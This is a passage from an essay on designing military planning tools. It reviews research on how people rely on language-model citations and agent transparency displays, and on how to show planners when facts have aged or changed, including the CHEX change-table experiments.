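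Some systems search for documents and give them to the model. The software can log which documents it retrieved, and that log is a real record of the sources the model was given. But it usually doesn't show which document, if any, led to a particular sentence. To find that out, the reader has to rely on what the model writes about its sources.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier checks of such citations. Liu and colleagues had people evaluate popular search engines built on language models and found that the answers frequently contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Alkaissi and McFarlane found that ChatGPT made up sources in a medical case study. Both checks covered older products than those military staffs were using in late 2026, so they show what kinds of error to look for but not how common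 those errors are now.

Even a fairly low error rate would matter in a long plan. Suppose a briefing has 40 citations and 4 of them don't support the claims next to them. A planner who opens five at random has only about a 43% chance of finding a bad one. If all five support their claims, the planner may assume the other 35 do too.

Many people also seem to take citations as showing where a system got its information. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, one participant saw a citation as a kind of explanation, since it implied that the system had given the information *because* it came from that source.

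### Sources and reliance on a language model

After the interviews, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of participants had answered each question correctly. For every question, participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

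ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers and explanations, but the researchers took the links from a different service, Perplexity, picking three at random for each response. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they didn't show where the answers came from. The experiment therefore tested whether good sources help people catch errors, not whether a true record of where an answer came from does.

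| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Participants who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions where the wrong answer seems plausible. Adding sources reversed this, as people followed fewer wrong answers and somewhat more right ones. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.002), so sources helped people tell them apart. Explanations mostly made people agree more often with both.

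Many participants would have chosen the same wrong answer without Theta, so the figures for wrong answers, including the 68.2%, overstate how many people the tool misled.

Even participants who opened a source usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the sources but didn't open any. Some may have opened the page without finding the relevant passage, or found it and misread it. Participants also chose whether to open a source, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect how careful they were to begin with.

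Whether a tool should add an explanation to its sources depends on how often the tool is right. When Theta was wrong, 31.8% of participants who saw only sources gave the right answer, against 23.1% of those who also saw an explanation. When Theta was right, the figures were 73.4% and 79.9%. If these figures held for tools of any accuracy, showing only sources would produce more right answers for a tool that is right less than about 57% of the time, but any planning tool worth using should be right more often than that. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, leaving out the explanation would make sense only if following a wrong output did more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a target list, but probably isn't true of most delivery schedules.

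Contradictions had a clearer effect. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave population figures that work out to about half. People agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This result rests on only three questions, but it suggests that a tool should show planners a conflict between two sources without making them click a link to find it.

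### Agents that explain their plans

Another line of research studies people who supervise a group of robots while an "intelligent agent" proposes what the robots should do. Many of these studies use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which divides what a display can show into three levels: the agent's goals, its reasons, and its predicted outcomes, including their uncertainty. The model covers more than provenance, because the reason for choosing a route isn't a source, although it may mention one.

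In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues used a task quite close to staff planning. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer, and for every mission the agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second. Each participant used displays with three levels of transparency, and the researchers looked at performance, trust and workload. A second plan is useful in this kind of experiment because it gives participants who doubt the first a definite alternative.

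*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes displays for two tasks. In one, an agent helps a person manage a team of robotic vehicles, and in the other, infantry work with a ground robot. In user tests, the person and the agent performed better together as transparency increased, and people's trust in the agent became better calibrated.

A higher performance score doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at spotting bad plans. Suppose the agent's first choice is right in 60 missions out of 80 and its second choice is right in the other 20. Two very different changes in behaviour could raise the score by about the same amount:

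| Hypothetical display | Right first choices accepted (of 60) | Wrong first choices accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42 | 12 | 50 |
| More detail, and people accept more of everything | 54 | 18 | 56 |
| More detail, and people judge better | 45 | 8 | 57 |

In the middle row, over-reliance rises from 60% to 90%, but the score still goes up because the agent is usually right. The finding about trust makes it less likely that greater acceptance alone explains the real results, since people who had only become more accepting would be unlikely to have better-calibrated trust. But well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee that people can tell which plans are wrong. The displays probably did more than raise acceptance, but we would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations to know how much more.

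Displays of uncertainty are a useful test, because they should sometimes make people *less* willing to follow the agent. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that trust didn't rise any further when the display added uncertainty. That may be a good sign, since average trust might not change if people trusted the doubtful plans less and the solid ones more. But it would also stay the same if everyone ignored the new information.

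*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that operators performed better and made more use of key parts of the display, but that showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable. Kim and colleagues found that participants rated Theta's responses highest when they had both an explanation and sources, although sources alone did more to help participants catch wrong answers. An armed force that chose a display based on officers' preferences could easily choose one that was worse at helping them catch errors.

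### Unopened sources and required checks

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one for all four of the questions that had them. Those 45 people, about 15% of the total, account for 57% of the cases in which somebody opened a source. Showing sources may therefore help a careful minority a lot and everyone else very little.

Participants had little reason to open sources, however, because they each got $3.75 no matter how many questions they answered correctly. In the earlier interview study, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the experiment. The studies differed in several ways, but the gap suggests that how often people open sources depends on the setting. A planner who has to defend a plan to a commander may behave more like the interview participants.

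Opening sources also takes time. Participants who opened one spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't, and gave the right answer 60.1% of the time instead of 49.2%. If opening the source caused both differences, each additional right answer took about 9 extra minutes. That would be worthwhile if a wrong answer sent a convoy on a 200-minute detour. Chen and colleagues, however, concluded from participants' own ratings that the benefits of transparency needn't come with a higher workload. The two results are compatible because reading a short reason on the same screen takes less effort than opening a separate document and searching through it.

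If a plan relies on 200 sources, checking them at one minute each would still take more than three hours. Software that tracks dependencies could rank the sources by how many steps would lose all their support without them, so the planner could start with those at the top. In the convoy example, the stock report would rank first. Checking the patrol report would protect only one step, unless the report turned out to be a copy.

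False reassurance is a harder problem, because sources can influence even people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that just seeing that sources were there made Theta's answers more credible. When Theta was wrong, adding sources raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 31.8% of them got those questions right. In *Black Box Warfare*, supporting data removed Israeli personnel's aversion to AI, and it could have worked in the same way.

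When Theta was wrong, participants agreed with it 75.8% of the time if they had sources but opened none, and 80.5% of the time if they had no sources. Unopened links therefore don't seem to have made people more gullible overall, though the people who skipped the links may have differed from the rest. The bigger danger is a tool that attaches a link to every claim, whether or not the document supports it. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a response look more trustworthy. Twenty-nine of their participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources, but that habit wouldn't protect anyone from a tool that always supplies them.

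One proposed solution is to require a check before acceptance, most simply by locking the "accept" button until the planner has opened the source. This would get planners to open the links, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to help much. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source by choice still submitted the wrong answer, and people who open one only to unlock a button will probably read it less carefully.

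A stricter version could ask the planner to look up a figure in the source before the tool shows the one it used. For example, the planner could be asked to read a bridge's weight limit in the patrol's report and type it in. If the two figures differ, the planner has to resolve the difference before accepting the plan. This would catch copying mistakes and citations that don't support their claims, and the planner would find it hard to complete the step without reading the report. The planner would also read the evidence before seeing the tool's answer, as in the aircraft experiments. The check wouldn't catch errors in the report itself, such as a patrol measuring the wrong bridge.

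If the tool required this for all 200 sources, planners would soon look for ways around it, perhaps by having a chatbot answer for them. The tool could limit the requirement to sources that support a large part of the plan, or to steps where a mistake could kill someone. It could also require the check when two reports seem to confirm each other but have no recorded origin, because that is when a planner is most likely to mistake 50% for 80%.

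Required checks should be tested with planted errors before anyone assumes they work. Researchers could give two groups of experienced planners the same set of plans, some with a wrong step that the source contradicts and some without. One group would have optional links to the sources, and the other would have to complete a check. If the checks work, the second group should follow fewer of the wrong steps without rejecting more of the right ones. The test would also need a few errors that the sources repeat, to see whether completing a check makes planners less likely to question the source.

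## Showing when information changed

A reliable source is little help if the fact has changed since the source reported it. An update history lets a planner see how old a fact is and what it replaced. In experiments, this kind of record helped people a great deal when their only job was to watch for changes, but much less when they had other work.

### What an update history needs to hold

For the bridge that the engineer patrol inspected on Monday, a full history might look like this:

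| Part of the history | Entry for the bridge |
|---|---|
| When the event happened | Repairs ended some time between Saturday's drone flight and 06:00 on Monday |
| When someone reported it | Monday 06:20, by radio |
| When someone entered it | Monday 07:30 |
| When someone last verified it | Monday 06:00, when the patrol inspected the deck |
| What the entry said before | "Closed, deck damaged" |
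| Which plans used the old version | Sunday's resupply plan, which takes a longer road |

The time of an event is often known only as a range, as with the bridge, because nobody was watching when it became usable. The time of entry matters when someone later reviews a decision. A planner who avoided the bridge at 07:00 on Monday made no mistake, because the map still showed it as closed.

The old value shows how much has changed. A new weight limit of 40 tonnes is a small change if the old limit was 42 and a large one if it was 80. The last row shows the staff which plans to look at again. Software can fill in that row only if it tracks which facts each plan depends on.

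### Old facts with recent dates

Many records show only one date, often the date of the last edit. If someone copies Monday's bridge report on Wednesday, or corrects the spelling of the bridge's name, the report can look newer than it is. Moving a database to a new system could do the same to thousands of entries at once. To avoid this, the software should keep a separate verification date and change it only when somebody has checked the fact itself.

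Pilots have died in accidents involving a similar problem. Some cockpit displays show a mosaic of images from the American weather radar network, along with the mosaic's age. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, warned pilots that this age is measured from when the mosaic was created, so the weather it shows could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates. In 20 minutes, a storm moving at 45 knots travels 15 nautical miles.

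*Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* (Hua, 2014) describes a fatal accident in Tennessee in 2010. The pilot's display indicated that the radar image was one minute old and that severe weather was about seven miles from his home base. The image was actually five minutes old, and the storm was already crossing the base as he tried to land. *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes a light aircraft that broke up over Texas in 2011 after entering a developing rain shower. The radar images available to the pilot should have shown him clear of the rain. Both pilots had reason to think they were safer than they were, though neither account proves that displaying the correct age of the image would have saved them.

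How a display shows the age of information also matters. Hua asked 21 people to use timestamps to decide which of two radar images was more recent. Some timestamps gave the age directly, as in "7 minutes old". Others gave a clock time or a time in UTC, the international standard that aviation uses. People were fastest and most accurate with the direct age, probably because they didn't have to subtract one time from another.

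Planning staffs often copy information into slides, where an age such as "7 minutes old" is wrong a minute later. A time such as "observed at 06:00" stays right. A planning tool could show the age on the screen and add the observation time to anything a user exports.

People may find it hard to allow for the age of a fact even when they know how old it is. In Hua's second experiment, 30 student pilots used delayed images to estimate a storm's current and future distance. They underestimated the current distance, which is a fairly safe mistake. But when the delay was long and the storm was fast, they overestimated the future distance, which could lead a pilot to fly too close. A planning tool could make some of this adjustment for the user. If a unit can move at 20 kilometres an hour and the last sighting is three hours old, the map could show a circle with a radius of 60 kilometres instead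 of a single point.

### How quickly facts go out of date

A simple model of ageing assumes that a fact is equally likely to change at any moment. Let λ be the rate of change and *t* the time since somebody verified the fact. If we divide *t* into *n* short intervals, the chance of a change in each is about λ*t*/*n*, and the chance that the fact survives all of them is

(1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*t*).

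Suppose buildings of a certain kind change use at a rate of 5% a year. After eight years, the chance that one still has the same use is e^(−0.05 × 8) = e^(−0.4), or 67%. For a mobile unit, it's easier to start from the half-life, the time after which a fact has a 50% chance of still holding. If a unit's position has a half-life of six hours, a day is four half-lives, and the chance that the unit is still there is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%.

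| Time since last verified | Building unchanged | Unit in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 1 day | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| 30 days | 99.6% | Almost 0% |
| 8 years | 67% | Almost 0% |

The model also shows how misleading an edit date can be. If somebody last verified a building eight years ago but edited its entry last week, a planner who goes by the edit date will think there is a 99.9% chance that the building is unchanged, when the actual chance is 67%.

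No single time limit suits both kinds of fact. A 30-day limit would let planners use positions that units had almost certainly left. In the earlier example, an item was worth checking once its chance of being wrong passed 3%, which takes about 16 minutes for the unit's position and about seven months for the building. If staff applied the 16-minute limit to everything, they would have to recheck every building 90 times a day.

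The age limit for a record also depends on how much harm an error would do. If an error about the building would do 100 times as much harm, the building would need to be checked again after about two days. So a record recent enough for choosing a parking area may be far too old for choosing a target.

A headquarters could estimate λ from its own records. Suppose it rechecks a random sample of 200 buildings that it last verified four years ago and finds that 36 have changed use. Then 82% are unchanged, and λ is −ln(0.82)/4, or about 5% a year. The sample has to be random, because analysts who recheck only buildings they suspect have changed will get too high a rate.

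The assumption of a constant rate can fail in several ways:

- **Some changes follow a schedule.** If a fuel convoy moves every night at 22:00, a position from 08:00 is still good at 21:00 and useless at 23:00. With a six-hour half-life, the model gives about 22% and 18% for those two times, which is wrong in both cases.
- **Events can change the rate.** A flood makes every bridge report on the river doubtful at once, and the start of a war can empty barracks that had been in use for decades.
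- **An average can hide two different groups.** If half of the buildings change at 10% a year and the other half never change, the average rate starts at 5%. After eight years, 72% of all the buildings are unchanged, but only 45% of those in the first group are.
- **A lack of news can be evidence.** Suppose analysts would have recorded 80% of changes in use. If they have recorded none for the building in the example, the chance that it is unchanged rises from 67% to 91%. This works only if their notes reach the database, which didn't happen at Minab.

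The model also assumes that the fact was right to begin with. If the original entry had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the building entry is correct now falls from 67% to about 60%.

### Noticing changes on a display

The ageing model is for changes that nobody has recorded. When a system does record a change, the planner still has to notice it. People often miss even a large change in a scene if something interrupts their view, even briefly, which psychologists call *change blindness*.

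DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested change blindness on a combat display with only eight objects of interest. In nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the changed object. In 15% of trials, they picked three wrong objects and then did no better than guessing. Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that people detected fewer than half of the changes to an icon when the change came just as they finished another task.

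Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John designed a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) to show changes in naval air monitoring. It detects significant changes to aircraft and lists them in a table beside the map. Each row gives the time, the aircraft and the type of change. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and users can sort the table to suit their task.

In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005), Smallman and St. John summarise their first experiment, from 2003. Undergraduates watched 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only a map of the current situation, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task.

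A plain list of changes improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't improve it further. On the crowded display, CHEX gave an "80% improvement" in speed over the map alone and 40% over the circles. The first figure could mean either that CHEX cut the time by 80% or that people worked 1.8 times as fast, which would cut it by 44%. *Getting Back Up to Speed*, a later manuscript by the same researchers (St. John and Smallman, 2006), gives slightly different figures for the experiment, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

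### Instant replay after an interruption

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared CHEX with a replay of the missed events as ways to catch up after an interruption. The 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, each with about 36 significant changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

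Each participant used one of five displays. The basic replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute interruption took six seconds to watch. The table shows three of the displays. The detection rates come from Smallman and St. John's summary, and the times exclude the interruptions.

| Display | Changes reported | Time to report a change seen live | Time to report a change during an interruption |
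|---|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Map with basic replay | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Map with CHEX | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Replay contained every change that participants had missed, but they had to spot the changes themselves, and watching it took time. They still used it about 32 times per scenario and showed no sign of abandoning it. A version that marked the changed aircraft during the replay raised detection to nearly 80%. Another display had no replay and kept the markers on the map until participants reported the changes. Participants missed few changes with it but made more errors than with any other display, apparently because they could see which aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

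This suggests that a planning tool should list the differences between versions of a plan, as well as storing every old version. A planner who has to compare Monday's and Tuesday's versions by eye will probably miss many of the differences.

The 100% for CHEX came from a test in which the software detected every significant change without error and the participants' only task was to report significant changes, so the table was close to a list of the answers. Only about seven people used each display, and some of the participants were recruited from the company that developed CHEX. The experiment shows that a list is much better than a replay for finding changes, but a real detector would miss some changes and flag others that don't matter.

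### Change tables for people with other work

Staff officers usually have other work to do while watching for changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes two experiments that tested a copy of CHEX with and without other tasks.

In the first study, 51 students defended a simulated ship. They had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive and fire missiles, while also watching for aircraft that turned hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9% of these critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that wasn't significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 points fewer misses with the table to about 5 points more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

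The table also had drawbacks. The group that had it reported a higher mental load (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3) and let significantly more aircraft hit the ship. Eye tracking showed they looked at the table only about 2.4% of the time. They were also more likely than the other group to look at a changed aircraft, or its row in the table, without noticing the change.

In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect changes. This time the table helped considerably. With it, students missed fewer changes, found them faster and reported a lower workload.

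This copy of CHEX might have been less useful than the original because it made no sound when a change occurred and listed every change, although only 8 of the 33 in each scenario were critical. But the same unfiltered table worked well in the second experiment, so the other tasks must explain much of the difference.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, used the same ship simulation to test how people recover from a 24-second interruption. Each of the 62 students had a change table, a timeline of approaching aircraft or no extra tool. Those with the table took 2.57 seconds to resume work, compared with 2.15 seconds for those with no tool, and reported a higher workload. They also defended the ship slightly less well, but that difference could be due to chance.

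The experiment tested the table's drawback more fairly than its benefit. To keep the scenarios comparable, the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption, so the table had no critical change to show when people came back. A delay of 0.4 seconds would also matter much less to someone planning tomorrow's convoys than to someone defending a ship.

None of these experiments took place in a working headquarters, and change tables may suit planning better than radar watching. A radar operator has to look away from the aircraft to read the table, whereas a planner can often read it at a natural break, such as the start of a shift or just before approving a plan. The results from busy students are evidence against putting a constantly growing list beside everything else on the screen, but weaker evidence against a short list that appears when the planner is about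 to decide.

### Deciding whether to redo the plan

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean and how to respond. CHEX mainly helps with detection, so a planner who has found a change still has to decide whether the plan still works.

Suppose a plan sends a convoy over a bridge whose weight limit then falls from 60 tonnes to 40. If the heaviest truck weighs 30 tonnes, the plan still works, but it would fail if the limit fell to 25. A tool could store the requirement ("at least 30 tonnes") with the plan and check each new limit against it. The planner would then see a warning only if the limit fell below 30 tonnes.

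This test can miss changes that matter. If a shorter road reopens, every requirement of the old plan still holds, so the test gives no warning even though a better plan is now possible. Several small changes can also cause trouble together. A convoy might still catch its ferry after a 20-minute delay at any one of three checkpoints but miss it if all three are slow.

Even when a change threatens the plan, redoing it may not be worthwhile. In an invented example, a change creates a 20% chance that a convoy will lose 200 minutes, an expected loss of 40 minutes. If a new plan would take 60 minutes of extra work and disruption, the staff should keep the old one. If the chance of the delay rises to 50%, the expected loss is 100 minutes and a new plan is worthwhile, provided it avoids the delay. Timing also matters, because a change that is easy to handle the evening before may be very disruptive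 once the trucks have left.

Planning with a language model can also hide changes. If an officer uploads Monday's stock report to a chatbot and the official record changes on Tuesday, the uploaded copy stays the same, and the chatbot may produce a sensible plan for Monday's stocks. A more capable model wouldn't solve this on its own, because it wouldn't have the new figure either. A system that searches for documents might retrieve both versions, and would need their dates to tell which is current. As a remedy, the software could record which version of each document it gives the model, and compare these with the current versions before anyone approves the plan.

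### Too many notices

A headquarters that announced every change would overwhelm its planners. If it kept 5,000 entries and each changed once every ten days on average, it would send 500 notices a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours. If only ten affected a current plan, a busy officer would have good reason to stop reading them.

The most promising approach is to notify only people whose plans used the old version. If current plans depend on 400 of the 5,000 entries, the number of notices falls to about 40 a day, or 20 minutes of reading. Testing the new values against each plan's requirements would reduce the number further. The other changes could stay in a log planners can search.

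Ranking the notices could also help. *Supporting dynamic change detection* suggests putting the most important changes at the top of the table or giving them a stronger colour. It also warns that automatic ranking makes mistakes and that users may rely on it too much. Rules can cover only the kinds of change that somebody anticipated. Spak's *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, a paper about military surveillance, points out that people find unexpected events particularly hard to detect. A filter could therefore hide the changes that planners are least likely to find unaided.

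The form of a notice affects how much it disrupts other work. St. John and Smallman advise against pop-up windows, which cover part of the map and demand attention even when the change is trivial. They prefer a short summary at the edge of the screen that the user can select for details. In their study of people supervising a mission, however, showing new messages directly on the map worked better than making people open them, as long as older messages stayed hidden. They suggest that the extra clutter may be worth accepting when someone has just returned from an interruption, because catching up is then their main task.

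Warnings about old information need limits too. If a tool flags every fact that has passed its expiry date, the list may never get shorter, because other facts expire as fast as staff can recheck the ones already listed. The tool could instead list the few facts where a recheck would prevent the most expected harm, based on their age, how quickly they change and how much of the plan depends on them.

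Any filter can cause staff to miss important changes, especially if they assume that no notice means nothing has changed. To find out how often this happens, they could review a random sample of the hidden changes. If they reviewed 100 a week and found that 3 had affected a plan, a filter that hides 460 changes a day would be hiding about 14 important ones daily, and they would need to loosen it.
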